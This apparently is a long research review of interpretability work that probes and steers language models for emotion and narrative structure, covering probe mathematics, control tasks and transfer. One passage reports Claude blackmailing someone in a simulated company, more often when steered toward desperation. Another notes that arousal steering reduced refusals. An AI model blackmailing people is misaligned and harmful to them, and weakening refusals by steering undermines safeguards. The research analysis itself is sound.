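Hollowell also checked how much of this geometry existed before Gemma processed the stories, by averaging the starting vectors of each story's tokens, which ignores word order.

| | Starting vectors | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Correlation with human valence | .48 | .72 |
| Correlation with human arousal | .18 | .67 |
| Cosine similarity of "afraid" and "scared" | .96 | .99 |

The pattern of similarities among the 171 emotions was also much the same at both points, scoring 0.88 on a measure where 1 means identical. Much of the emotion map therefore comes from the vocabulary of the stories. The names of the emotions don't explain this, because none of the 300 stories that Hollowell checked contained the name of its own emotion. Gemma's layers improve the match with valence and supply most of the match with arousal, the less stable of the two dimensions. The same baseline would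 be worth running on the SimpleStories maps, because much of their .93 correlation with human data may also come from the words rather than the model.

To see whether the vectors applied beyond Claude's fiction, Hollowell measured how strongly each one responded to the tokens of other texts. Pairs of emotions with similar vectors tended to respond to the same tokens, with a correlation of .91. Some of this correlation is unavoidable, since two vectors that point in nearly the same direction give nearly the same score to any activation. Individual peaks are unreliable for tracing an arc. At least 52% of the vectors peaked on tokens that, by their structure, have no emotional meaning. Even when a document contained the emotion's name, the peak fell on that word only 6.1% of the time.

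Two dimensions also leave out a lot. In Gemma, the first two components together account for about 40% of the variance among the emotion vectors, and the third accounts for nearly as much as the second. Choi and Weber (2026), in *Latent Structure of Affective Representations in Large Language Models*, found variance spread over many more dimensions in Gemma-2-9B and Mistral-7B. They measured the spread with the participation ratio, which uses the variances λ along each dimension:

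participation ratio = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

It equals 1 if all the variance lies along one dimension, and *n* if *n* dimensions share it equally. Choi and Weber got about 17 for Gemma with 20 emotions, where the maximum is 19. The result may be this high partly because of how they measured distance. They defined the distance between two emotions as the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell them apart, and in Gemma the average accuracy was over 90%. Nearly every pair of emotions was therefore about equally far apart, and 20 points at equal distances from one another need 19 dimensions.

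Choi and Weber still found a recognisable emotion map in the two largest dimensions. It was shaped like a V, with neutral near the point and positive and negative emotions along the two arms. The shape makes sense if very pleasant and very unpleasant emotions both tend to be intense. They rotated and scaled the map to fit human ratings of valence and arousal, then shuffled the emotion names 2,000 times to measure how well it would fit by chance. The real fit was significantly better than chance in 36 of Gemma's 42 layers and 17 of Mistral's 32.

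This label test is sounder than treating distances as independent, but the design is less suited to stories. The texts were Reddit comments, and the prompt listed the possible emotions and asked the model to choose one. Choi and Weber then built the map only from comments the model had classified correctly, which for Gemma was about 19% of them. The activations could therefore reflect the task of choosing a label as well as the emotion in the text. Bigelow and colleagues avoided this problem by recording Llama's activations with only the story as input.

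### Steering the mood

None of these maps shows that a model uses the emotions on them. Bigelow and colleagues therefore steered Llama with two kinds of vector and asked it to rate the stories again. One kind was made from a probe's weights, and the other from the difference between the average activations of two contrasting sets of examples.

Adding a probe's vector at a single layer had almost no effect on the ratings. Probes at later layers showed that this was because the change disappeared within a few layers, as if the rest of the network had corrected it. Adding vectors at seven layers at once did change the ratings. Adding the difference between averages changed them even at one layer and had fewer side effects, but it could not move the intended rating as far.

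The side effects were systematic. Steering towards sadness also raised Llama's ratings for anger and lowered those for happiness. The researchers could partly predict these effects from how close the concepts were on the map of ratings, with a correlation of .65 for emotions and .42 for genres. Closeness did not predict the side effects for the arbitrary concepts. The successful predictions are better evidence for the map than the paths are, because the researchers made the map without using steering results.

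Some of the correlation could come from including the six combinations where the researchers steered and measured the same concept. The reported *p*-value of .01 for genres is what a standard test gives for 36 combinations, which would include these six. They have a distance of zero and would normally show the largest effects, so including them raises the correlation even if the side effects follow no pattern. This should also have raised the correlation for the arbitrary concepts, although steering had weaker effects on its targets there. The side effects themselves might come from the examples used to make the vectors. If sad stories tend to contain anger, a vector made from them will contain some anger too.

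These experiments changed Llama's answers to questions about a story but did not test whether it would continue the story differently. Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing that in *Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs*. They averaged the activations for Reddit comments expressing each of 27 emotions and subtracted the average for neutral comments. Then they used regression to find the two perpendicular directions that best matched Llama's ratings of the 27 emotion names for valence and arousal.

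The fitted directions matched those ratings with correlations of .97 and .87, but the regression had used the same ratings to fit them. A more demanding test compared the directions with human ratings of 44,728 English words, and the correlation was .71 for valence and only .23 for arousal. Sun and colleagues think that arousal depends more on context, so a single word carries less information about it. Hollowell's starting vectors showed a similar gap between valence and arousal.

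Sun and colleagues then steered Llama along these directions while it answered 130 emotionally neutral prompts, including story openings. A separate program rated the responses' valence and arousal from 1 to 5.

| Steering towards | Change in valence | Change in arousal |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasant | +0.75 | +0.49 |
| Unpleasant | −0.73 | +0.22 |
| Activated | almost none | +0.50 |
| Calm | almost none | −0.16 |

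Steering toward either positive or negative valence raised arousal, much as expected from the V-shaped map. Making the text more intense was also much easier than making it calmer.

However, steering can change a story's mood without changing its plot. Sun and colleagues also found that steering for high arousal made Llama refuse far fewer requests, while random directions had no systematic effect. They suggest that steering directly changes the probability of words that typically begin refusals, such as "sorry". Steering a story could likewise fill it with gloomy words while the events stay the same. If a researcher steered the bus story towards sadness after the fifth sentence, the text's scores would probably fall, but the researcher would still need to check whether Ruth starts the engine again to see if the plot had changed.

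Sofroniew and colleagues used steering to change what happened as well as how it sounded. They put Claude in a simulated company where it could blackmail someone, and it did so 22% of the time. *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?* (Goldenberg and Gross, 2026) reports that this rose to 72% when the team steered towards "desperate" and away from "calm", and fell to 0% when they did the reverse. The scenario is not a short story, but the choice resembles one that a desperate character might face. Of these results, this is the strongest evidence that emotion vectors can affect events, although steering can have effects that a vector doesn't have at its ordinary strength, as Che and Li found with a different feature.

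The psychologists Goldenberg and Gross accept that the vectors influence Claude's output but argue that they represent the concepts of emotions and are not themselves emotions. Human fear varies from one occasion to the next, narrows attention and speeds up decisions, and they see no comparable reorganisation in Claude. This objection matters less for research on fiction than for questions about Claude's own states, since a model could follow Ruth's last shift with only a concept of sadness.

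## How a linear probe works and what its score can hide

The emotion studies turned labelled activations into directions in two ways. Bigelow and colleagues trained linear probes, while Sofroniew and colleagues compared average activations. These methods can give quite different directions for the same stories. A high score from either method may also reflect the words, the labels or the sample size more than anything narrative.

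### Finding a direction from labelled stories

Suppose a researcher has activations from some stories about loyalty and some about revenge. A logistic regression probe multiplies each number in an activation *h* by a weight, adds up the results and turns the sum into a probability:

P(loyalty) = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*))

The weights *w* form a direction in activation space, and *b* sets the point along it where the probability passes one half. Training looks for the *w* and *b* that minimise

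−(1/*N*) Σ log P(correct label) + λ‖*w*‖²

over the *N* training stories. The first part is large when the probe gives the correct labels low probabilities. The second is a penalty on large weights, and the researcher chooses its strength, λ. With more than two labels, the probe has a set of weights for each label and scales the results so that the probabilities add up to 1.

For numerical labels, such as sadness ratings, a common choice is ridge regression. It predicts *ŷ* = *w* · *h* + *b* and minimises Σ(*y* − *ŷ*)² + λ‖*w*‖². If the activations and ratings are centred, the solution is

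*w* = (*X*ᵀ*X* + λ*I*)⁻¹ *X*ᵀ*y*

where each row of *X* is one activation, *y* is the list of ratings and *I* is the identity matrix.

The difference of means needs no training at all:

*d* = (average activation for loyalty) − (average activation for revenge)

A new story counts as loyal if its score along *d* is above the midpoint between the scores of the two averages.

Suppose, for example, that activations have only two entries. Loyalty moves an activation by (1, 0), and revenge moves it by (−1, 0). A lot of dialogue moves it by (2, 2), and very little dialogue moves it by (−2, −2).

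| Story | Activation | Score along the difference of means, (2, 0) | Score along ridge weights, (1, −1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loyalty, much dialogue | (3, 2) | 6 | 1 |
| Loyalty, little dialogue | (−1, −2) | −2 | 1 |
| Revenge, much dialogue | (1, 2) | 2 | −1 |
| Revenge, little dialogue | (−3, −2) | −6 | −1 |

The two averages are (1, 0) and (−1, 0), so the difference of means is (2, 0) and the midpoint is 0. The resulting probe gets two of the four stories wrong, because dialogue affects the first entry more than the theme does. Ridge regression with labels of +1 and −1 and no penalty gives the weights (1, −1), which classify all four correctly. The second entry depends only on dialogue, so subtracting it cancels the effect of dialogue on the first entry. Logistic regression finds the same direction.

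*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) calls the probe's direction a filter and the difference of means a pattern. A filter is the best direction for reading a concept, while a pattern is the direction in which activations move when the concept changes. In steering, adding the filter (1, −1) to an activation makes the story more about loyalty but also removes some dialogue, whereas adding the pattern (2, 0) changes only the theme. This may partly explain why Bigelow and colleagues could change Llama's ratings at a single layer with a difference of means but not with a probe's weights.

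Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, describe the same problem for directions that separate true statements from false ones. They recommend the difference of means. When the new data resemble the training data, they also multiply it by the inverse of the covariance matrix within each class, which amounts to linear discriminant analysis, a standard method. (In the example, the inverse covariance matrix of all four activations turns (2, 0) into (2, −2), the ridge direction.) In their tests, the difference of means was about as accurate as logistic regression, and its directions had more influence on the model's answers.

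### Regularisation and the fitting of noise

Penalties such as λ‖*w*‖² are a form of regularisation, which limits how closely a probe can fit its training data. Without a penalty, logistic regression would never settle on final weights for the four stories. The weights (1, −1) give each correct label a probability of 0.73, (5, −5) give 0.99, and scaling the weights up further always raises the probability. A penalty stops this growth, but it also changes the direction of the weights. With λ = 16, the ridge weights point along (2, −1), and the loyalty story with little dialogue scores exactly zero. As λ grows further, the direction approaches the difference of means.

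Regularisation matters most when there are few examples. With fewer activations than dimensions, a probe can fit almost any labels because it has more weights to adjust than labels to match. If the labels are "yes" and "no", it can usually separate even random ones when there are fewer than about twice as many activations as dimensions.

A linear probe can single out a small group even more easily. For example, its direction could be the sum of 17 random vectors of 768 numbers, each number with a variance of 1. Each of the 17 then has a dot product of about 768 with the direction, mostly from its product with itself, while other random vectors score around 0 with a standard deviation of about 114. The direction therefore picks the 17 out of thousands almost perfectly, although it is useless on new vectors.

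Researchers can also limit a probe by giving it fewer numbers. Abdelwahab and colleagues used PCA to shrink Llama-3-8B's activations before probing for ambition. At layer 15, accuracy on new texts was 74% with 20 numbers, 80% with 80, and 91% with all 4,096. A few large components therefore held much of the signal, but a very small probe would have missed some of it.

Researchers need validation data, separate from the training and test data, to choose λ and the layer. Suppose probes at 32 layers have learned nothing, and a researcher tests each one on 100 stories, half of them about loyalty. Each score will be about 50%, give or take 5 points. If the layers were independent, the best of the 32 would score about 60% on average. Neighbouring layers are similar, so the inflation is smaller in practice.

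But validation data of the same kind can't reveal every bad choice. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (Poulis, Crovella and Terzi, 2026) trained probes on statements such as "The city of Paris is in France". In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the probes were nearly perfect from layer 4 onwards. But on negated statements, such as "The city of Paris is not in Australia", the probes from layers 4 to 10 had an AUROC near 0, so they ranked almost every false statement above the true ones. Probes from the middle layers worked on both kinds of statement. A validation set without negations would have made layer 4 look as good as any other.

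### Accuracy, recall and base rates

Suppose that 50 of 1,000 sentences are turning points, a base rate of 5%. A probe correctly flags 40 of them and wrongly flags 95 other sentences.

| | Probe | Always answering "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 89.5% | 95% |
| Recall for turning points | 80% | 0% |
| Recall for other sentences | 90% | 100% |
| Macro-averaged recall | 85% | 50% |

A rule that always gives the same answer has higher accuracy than the probe. Recall is the share of a class that the probe finds, and macro-averaged recall is the plain average over the classes, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. On this measure, always giving the same answer scores 50% with two classes and 20% with five. But a probe can have high macro-averaged recall and still raise many false alarms. Only 40 of the 135 sentences the probe flagged were turning points, so its precision is 30%.

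Average precision suits searches for rare events better. The researcher ranks the sentences by the probe's score, notes the precision at each true turning point, and averages these values. If there are three turning points, at ranks 1, 3 and 6, then

average precision = (1/1 + 2/3 + 3/6) / 3 ≈ 0.72

A random ranking has an average precision roughly equal to the base rate. An average precision of 0.30 is therefore six times better than guessing when 5% of sentences are turning points, but no better than guessing when 30% are. Guessing gives an AUROC of 0.5 at any base rate, which makes AUROC easy to compare across datasets. But when turning points are rare, most of the sentences a probe flags can be false positives even if its AUROC is high.

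### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe may also score well by memorising words. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how easily it can do this. They kept the real activations and the same set of labels, but gave each distinct word one random label in every occurrence. In a control task for parts of speech, "depot" might always be labelled a verb and "the" always an adjective. The labels have no linguistic meaning, so a probe can learn them only by recognising each word and memorising its label. It cannot predict the labels of words missing from the training data, which limits its score.

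Hewitt and Liang then defined

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They tested this on ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Parts of speech | Control task | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear, with only 10 directions | 97.0% | 64.0% | 33.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The neural network's accuracy was slightly higher, but it could have got there by memorising words. Even the linear probe memorised a lot. Selectivity also reversed the ranking of ELMo's first two layers. The second layer scored slightly lower than the first on parts of speech, but its selectivity was 31.4, compared with 26.0 for the first. Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer may have scored higher only because words are easier to identify there.

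Two papers question selectivity as a measure of probes. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb, but its label never changes in a control task. The best possible model for the control task therefore only memorises, which makes the task an odd comparison for real language. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), the paper's own method scored 74.48% on a control task. That score would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

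One alternative, minimum description length, counts how many bits it takes to transmit both the labels and the probe that predicts them, so a probe that has to memorise thousands of words needs many bits. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) reports that this method needs less tuning than selectivity does.

Conditional probing addresses the problem more directly. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, train one probe on a baseline joined to the activation and another on the baseline joined to zeros:

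added information = score(baseline, activation) − score(baseline, zeros)

If the baseline is the word's starting vector, the difference measures how much the activation adds to the word's identity. In RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, part-of-speech information seemed to fade in later layers. The conditional version showed that only the information already available from the words faded, while the information that depended on context lasted into deeper layers.

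For stories, the control should match the shortcut a probe is most likely to use, which may not be the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which activations from successive steps of a model's reasoning would work when copied into another run. Activations from earlier steps worked more often, so a probe could succeed by detecting the step number. One control therefore gave every activation at the same step the same random label, and another shuffled the real labels among activations at the same step. The real probes beat the second control in all 50 cases, with an average AUROC advantage of 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B. The same controls would work for a probe that detects low points in stories, with sentence numbers in place of step numbers.

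Shuffling all the labels is a much weaker check. It can reveal a mistake in the test procedure, but it can't rule out that a probe relies on vocabulary. *From Encoding to Generation* (2026) probed for ten emotions and got 63.6% accuracy. A probe trained on shuffled labels got 10.6%, about the same as guessing, but a classifier that saw only word counts got 54.6%, so the activations added just nine points. Abdelwahab and colleagues' probes also fell to about 50% with shuffled labels, even though averaged starting vectors were enough to detect ambition in most texts.

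### When a direction fails to transfer

A probe can pass such controls and still have learned something narrower than its label suggests. Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, trained probes to tell rhetorical questions from genuine ones on Twitter and Reddit. Probes trained on one site had an AUROC of about 0.7 to 0.8 on the other, which suggests a shared concept. But when the researchers compared the 20% of questions that the transferred probe ranked as most rhetorical with the top 20% for a probe trained on the target site, the overlap was often below 0.2. (They divided the number of questions on both lists by the number on either, so two random lists would score about 0.11.)

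The highest-ranked examples suggest why. Among the Reddit texts, the direction learned from Reddit ranked long arguments built around rhetorical questions highest, while the direction learned from Twitter ranked short, punchy questions highest. The text it ranked second was a comment that annotators had marked as a genuine request for information. A literary label such as "irony" or "tragedy" could easily cover a similar mixture. Two probes for tragedy might both work on a new collection even though one detects deaths and the other detects gloomy narration.

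However, a general direction can exist even when probes transfer poorly. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) probed Llama-3.3-70B for five kinds of truth, including truth within fiction, such as the fact that Frodo carried the One Ring to Mordor. Probes trained on one kind worked well on the others. They mostly failed, with an AUROC of around 0.55, on lies that the model told to agree with a user and on statements made after a user had asked for dishonesty. Yet a single probe trained on all the data worked well throughout, so there was a general direction that the narrower training sets had not been enough to find.

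Ying and colleagues could predict transfer almost perfectly by comparing probe directions, but only after weighting each dimension by how much the test activations varied along it:

similarity = *w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ᵦ / √(*w*ₐᵀΣ*w*ₐ × *w*ᵦᵀΣ*w*ᵦ)

Σ is the covariance matrix of the test activations, so the formula gives the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. Two directions can therefore look very different and still give similar scores, if they differ mainly along dimensions in which the activations hardly vary. This correlation explained 98% of the variation in transfer, compared with 56% for ordinary cosine similarity.

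The meaning of a direction can also change within one text. Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, trained a probe to tell factual from non-factual answers in Gemma 3 27B. After a role-play conversation about chakras or the model's consciousness, the direction flipped for questions on that topic, so that false answers scored as more factual than true ones. Answers to general science questions changed little. Explicitly fictional stories had a much weaker effect, so the problem may be smaller when a model reads fiction than when it speaks as one of the characters.

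A probe trained on narrow texts may also fail on other kinds of text. *How Much is Left?* trained probes to predict the remaining length of a text, then tested them on other datasets. Probes trained on natural text beat a constant guess in 29 of 44 tests, but probes trained on synthetic tasks did so in only 2 of 28. The synthetic tasks, which included counting, were much narrower than generated stories, but the result is still a reason to test a probe on human fiction if it was trained on machine-written fiction.

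Probes can transfer better between related models. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (Tsatsos, 2026) trained probes for harmful requests on four base models and applied them unchanged to later versions of the same models. The direction for harmful requests had rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUROC on the original prompt set changed by less than 0.03.

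### *Pride and Prejudice* in BERT

In *Do BERT Embeddings Encode Narrative Dimensions?*, Bei, Chun and colleagues (2026) used a linear probe to look for elements of narrative in BERT, an older Google model that learned to fill in missing words. BERT reads in both directions, so its activation for a word also reflects the words that follow. The researchers had ChatGPT label 5,088 tokens, here meaning words and short phrases, from the first five chapters of *Pride and Prejudice* as time, space, causality, character or "other", and they checked every label by hand.

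They trained a logistic regression probe on 70% of the tokens, using the 768 numbers from BERT's last layer, and tested it on the rest. To stop the probe from ignoring rare labels, they weighted each training error by

weight = *N* / (5 × number of training tokens with that label)

An error on causality counted about 150 times as much as an error on "other". The probe was 94% accurate, compared with 47% for a probe trained on random vectors. Bei and colleagues conclude that BERT encodes meaningful narrative information.

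| Label | Test tokens | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other | 1,071 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Character | 353 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Time | 54 | 0.75 | 0.80 |
| Space | 41 | 0.53 | 0.66 |
| Causality | 8 | 0.50 | 0.75 |

The 47% makes the result look better than it is. Always answering "other" would score 70%, and the probe's accuracy is 24 points above that. The probe on random vectors did worse than this constant answer because the weighting made it guess rare labels more often. On macro-averaged recall, a more informative measure, the probe scored 0.83, compared with 0.20 for any constant answer, so it learned to tell the labels apart.

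But it may have learned to do so largely from the words themselves. Pronouns and proper nouns make up 79% of the character tokens. A program that labelled every pronoun and proper noun "character" and everything else "other" could reach about 88% accuracy without using BERT. It would score somewhat lower in practice, because some of these words don't refer to characters, such as "it" when it refers to a thing, or "Netherfield", which is a house. The labelling instructions also tied pronouns to character and prepositions to space. Bei and colleagues acknowledge this and leave a baseline that uses only parts of speech to future work. They also report no baseline that uses only the identity of each word.

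The random split makes memorisation easy. It assigned individual tokens to the training and test sets, so names such as Bennet and Bingley probably occur in both, as do "he", "she" and "therefore". Neighbouring words from one sentence can also fall in different sets. Holding out whole chapters would have kept each sentence in one set, and holding out another novel would have reduced the overlap in names.

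The random vectors can't be used to detect memorisation either, because each token got its own vector. Two occurrences of "Bingley" had nothing in common, so the probe couldn't recognise the word. This differs from Hewitt and Liang's control task, which would keep BERT's activations and give each word type a random label. Giving every occurrence of a word the same random vector would have produced a word-identity baseline instead.

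The causality result rests on only 25 tokens, which come from seven word types: "for" (11 times), "therefore" (6), "because" (3), "since" (2), and "consequently", "thereby" and "so" (once each). Seventeen were in the training set, so few that a direction in 768 dimensions could single them out by chance. The probe found six of the eight in the test set, a recall of 0.75 with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.41 to 0.93. Those eight tokens also determine a fifth of the macro-averaged recall.

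The one hint that the probe detects more than vocabulary comes from the word "for", which is sometimes causal and sometimes not. The probe had some success separating the two uses, which a list of words cannot do. But the labels for "for" were inconsistent. The annotators marked it as causal in "what an establishment it would be for one of them" and as "other" in "What a fine thing for our girls". Bei and colleagues call the probe's success noteworthy but not conclusive.

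We would learn little about plot even from a perfect score, because a "character" token is just a mention of a person and a "causality" token is just a connecting word. In the bus story, the old man's remark plausibly causes Ruth to start the engine again, but no word marks the connection, so there would be nothing to label with this method.

### Decodable without forming clusters

Bei and colleagues also asked whether the labels would emerge without training a probe. They removed the "other" tokens, which left 1,518, and used k-means to sort the activations into 12 clusters. To compare the clusters with the four remaining labels, they used the adjusted Rand index (ARI), which looks at every pair of tokens:

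ARI = (*S* − *E*) / ((*A* + *B*)/2 − *E*)

*A* is the number of pairs with the same label, *B* is the number in the same cluster, and *S* is the number that share both a label and a cluster. *E* is the value of *S* expected by chance, *AB* divided by the total number of pairs. An ARI of 1 means the clusters match the labels exactly, and random clustering gives about 0. The result was .081, which Bei and colleagues describe as close to random.

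The ARI is partly a product of the setup, because 12 clusters cannot match four labels one to one. About 78% of the tokens were labeled as characters. If k-means had put time, space and causality each in its own perfect cluster and divided the characters evenly among the other nine, the ARI would still be only about .11, even though no cluster would contain a wrong token. Better evidence of a mismatch is that characters dominated 11 of the 12 clusters and time dominated the other, leaving none for space or causality.

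A probe can succeed where clustering fails because it can use a single direction, while k-means uses distances across all of them. In the four-story example, the two stories with a lot of dialogue are 2 units apart, while the two loyalty stories are 5.7 apart, so k-means with two clusters groups the stories by dialogue. The ARI for theme is −0.5, worse than chance, even though a linear probe can identify every story's theme.

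With more dimensions, the effect is stronger. Suppose two labels lie at +1 and −1 along one direction, with a standard deviation of 0.25 around each, and activations vary with a standard deviation of 1 along 767 other directions. A probe that uses the right direction makes about one mistake in 30,000. But the average squared distance between two activations is about 1,534 if they have the same label and 1,538 if they don't, with a standard deviation of about 78, so the labels have almost no effect on which activations are neighbours.

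Real activations can behave similarly. In *From Encoding to Generation*, assigning each text to the emotion with the nearest average activation gave 52.1% accuracy, compared with 63.6% for the linear probe. Poulis and colleagues found that a probe separated true from false statements about how many of five cities were in a given country with an AUROC of 0.82. But when they plotted the activations along the probe's direction and the direction of greatest remaining variance, the true and false statements were almost indistinguishable.

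## Probing for incoherence and for events not yet written

Whether a sentence fits a story depends on what came before it, and its importance to the plot depends partly on what comes after, so no list of words is enough to determine either. This makes coherence and later events better tests of a probe than the pronouns and connecting words in *Pride and Prejudice*.

### The same sentence in two stories

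*Mary, the Cheeseburger-Eating Vegetarian* (de Langis, Öncel and colleagues, 2026) studies incoherence using a design from the psychology of reading, with 25 pairs of short stories. The stories in each pair have the same introduction, ending and target sentence, such as "Mary ordered a cheeseburger and fries", but differ in what they say before the target sentence. Mary has never worried about her diet in the coherent version, but has been a strict vegetarian for ten years in the incoherent one. Eighteen of the pairs came from experiments on human readers, and the researchers wrote the other seven with help from Claude and feedback from psychologists.

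The researchers ran the stories through six open models and trained linear probes to tell the incoherent versions from the coherent ones. Some probes used the activation at the last token of the target sentence, and others used the activation at the last token of the story. The researchers divided the stories into ten groups, keeping both versions of each story in the same group. They trained on nine groups and tested on the tenth, then repeated this until they had tested every group.

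| Model | Probe at target sentence | Probe at end of story | Perplexity of target sentence | Model's own coherence ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 85% | 67% | 88% | 59% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 94% | 82% | 88% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 80% | 68% | 69% | 72% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 96% | 82% | 83% | 71% |
| R1-Distill-Llama 8B | 85% | 60% | 85% | 52% |
| Qwen3 8B | 84% | 63% | 77% | 74% |

Each figure is the accuracy of one way of separating the two versions, and guessing would score 50%.

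The pairing rules out word cues in the target sentence. The sentence's last token has the same starting vector in both versions, so any later difference must come from the earlier text, through attention. But the earlier text might contain its own cues, because an incoherent story has to set up a strong expectation before breaking it and may therefore use words like "strict" and "always" more often. A probe just before the target sentence could test this. The contradiction hasn't happened yet at that point, so any accuracy above chance would have to come from the set-up. De Langis and colleagues do not report such a probe.

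With only 50 stories, the scores are also imprecise. An accuracy of 80%, or 40 correct answers, has a 95% confidence interval of about 67% to 89% if the answers are independent. If the two stories in each pair were always both right or both wrong, there would effectively be only 25 results, and the interval would be about 61% to 91%. An accuracy of 60% at the end of a story has an interval of 46% to 72% even if the answers are independent, so the smaller models may be at chance there.

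The paper's abstract describes the separation as disappearing by the end of the narrative, but the two largest models still reached 82%. The drop also doesn't necessarily mean that the models lost the information. It could remain in the activations at the target sentence, where later tokens can retrieve it through attention.

### Incoherent or only surprising?

A probe that separates the two versions may detect only that the target sentence was unexpected. The usual measure of how unexpected a text is to a model is perplexity:

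perplexity = exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log P(token given all earlier tokens))

where *n* is the number of tokens. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among ten equally likely tokens. All six models gave the incoherent target sentences higher perplexity on average. As the table shows, perplexity alone separated the versions with 69% to 88% accuracy, and for Llama 3.1 8B it did slightly better than the probe.

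An event can be surprising without being incoherent, as in many good stories. De Langis and colleagues did not try to separate surprise from incoherence in the first version of their paper, released in December 2025. The final version adds "qualified" stories, which explain the contradiction away. In Mary's case, her friend Joan overhears people at a party talking about a strict vegetarian and wrongly assumes they mean Mary. The cheeseburger is then coherent, although the story still mentions a vegetarian.

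| Versions compared | Probe accuracy across the six models |
|---|---|
| Incoherent and coherent | 80% to 92% |
| Incoherent and qualified | 41% to 64% |
| Coherent and qualified | 43% to 54% |

De Langis and colleagues conclude from the second row that the models have no robust representation of coherence. The third row makes this harder to interpret. A probe could not easily tell the qualified stories from the coherent ones, as it should have if the activations reflected only surprise at a cheeseburger after talk of vegetarians, because the qualified stories would then resemble the incoherent ones. Perhaps the qualified stories fall between the coherent and incoherent ones, and there were too few of them to separate from either. That would be similar to human readers, since earlier experiments found that an explanation only partly removes the effect of a contradiction on them.

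Some of the scores are also strangely low. The researchers say they report the best layer, and even if the probes were only guessing, the best of several dozen should score above 50%, not 41%. I give this test little weight either way.

A more direct check would be to give a probe the perplexity first and then see whether adding the activations improves its predictions. This takes a lot of data, and 25 pairs of stories would almost certainly be too few. *Confidence Without Cause* (2026) probed for a model's sensitivity to shortcuts in physics problems and compared the probe with a predictor based on the model's uncertainty. The probe's AUROC was 0.033 higher, but even with 135 families of problems, the 95% interval for the difference ran from −0.074 to +0.141.

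### Ratings, settings and characters

De Langis and colleagues also asked the models to rate each story's coherence from 1 to 7, using 30 variations of the prompt. Llama 3.1 70B showed the largest gap, with an average rating of 6.47 for the coherent stories and 4.61 for the incoherent ones. Qwen2.5 7B's averages were 6.63 and 6.61. Asking for "true" or "false" instead of a number did not help. The two reasoning models, which write out their reasoning before answering, sometimes reported contradictions that weren't there. For example, Qwen3 8B called it odd that a character did extra workouts before and after his walks.

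The probes had an easier task than the models, so these results don't necessarily mean that the models detect incoherence but fail to report it. The researchers trained the probes on labelled stories and applied them at the exact sentence where the contradiction occurs, whereas the models had to find the contradiction in a finished story. The models also date from 2024 and 2025, and newer ones may well give better ratings.

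Ten of the contradictions involve the setting, such as a rainstorm in the desert. The other 15 involve a character, such as a woman who loves dogs but hides from one. The probes were generally more accurate on the setting contradictions, which also raised perplexity more. The researchers suggest that models rely more on general knowledge of the world than on what a story has established about a character.

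The perplexity results are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the target sentences about settings were harder to predict in both versions. In the original 18 pairs, Llama 3.1 8B's average perplexity rose from 22.1 to 35.8 for settings and from 6.5 to 11.3 for characters. The increase for settings is larger in absolute terms, but slightly smaller as a ratio (1.6 compared with 1.7). Across the six models, the ratios range from 1.5 to 2.1 for settings and from 1.5 to 2.2 for characters, so there is no clear difference between the two.

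The comparison with people has a similar gap. Human readers spent about the same time on both kinds of target sentence (1,968 and 1,914 milliseconds), but the researchers did not test whether a contradiction slowed readers more in one kind of story than in the other. Comparing people with the models would require that test.

### Predicting the kind of event to come

Jung and colleagues probed for what a story had not reached yet. Four chat models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, from the OLMo, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, wrote 500 stories each. Another language model, gpt-6-sol, marked the main events, 23,355 in all, or about 12 per story. It then labelled each event with one or more kinds of change:

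- *Internal* changes happen within a character, such as a decision or a realisation (54.5% of events).
- *Social* changes happen between characters, such as a new alliance or a quarrel (25.8%).
- *World-state* changes happen in the outside world, such as an injury or the loss of an object (58.1%).

In the bus story, the old man's remark is arguably a social event, and when Ruth starts the engine, that is both an internal and a world-state event. The labels are coarse, but they apply to any plot, so a probe can use the same ones for a romance and a shipwreck story.

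Three human judges checked these events, along with some decoys. A majority of the judges accepted 4.9% of the decoys that contained only description and 28.6% of those that contained minor actions, so minor actions are somewhat hard to distinguish from main events. The machine's labels for the kinds of change agreed with individual judges at least as well as the judges agreed with one another. All the stories in this check came from OLMo.

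The researchers then trained a separate logistic regression probe for each layer, kind of change and horizon (the number of events ahead). For example, at a horizon of three, a probe takes the activation at the end of event 5 and predicts whether event 8 is social. As before, all the data from a story stayed in the same split.

For the next event, the mean average precision over the three kinds ranged from .643 for Qwen to .754 for Gemma, compared with base rates of .430 to .473. Events were an average of 344 characters apart, so the next event usually came later than the next sentence. Scores stayed significantly above the base rate for at least the next four events in every model, and for the next nine in Gemma.

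### What the text alone predicts

A comparison with text-only predictors weakens these results as evidence that the models can roughly predict where a story is going several events in advance.

*Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) points out that if a model computes its activations deterministically, they contain no information that the input lacks. Probing is therefore useful for testing whether the model has put the information into a form that a simple probe can use more easily. If a probe on another representation of the same text works just as well, the activation probe's success may show only that stories are fairly predictable.

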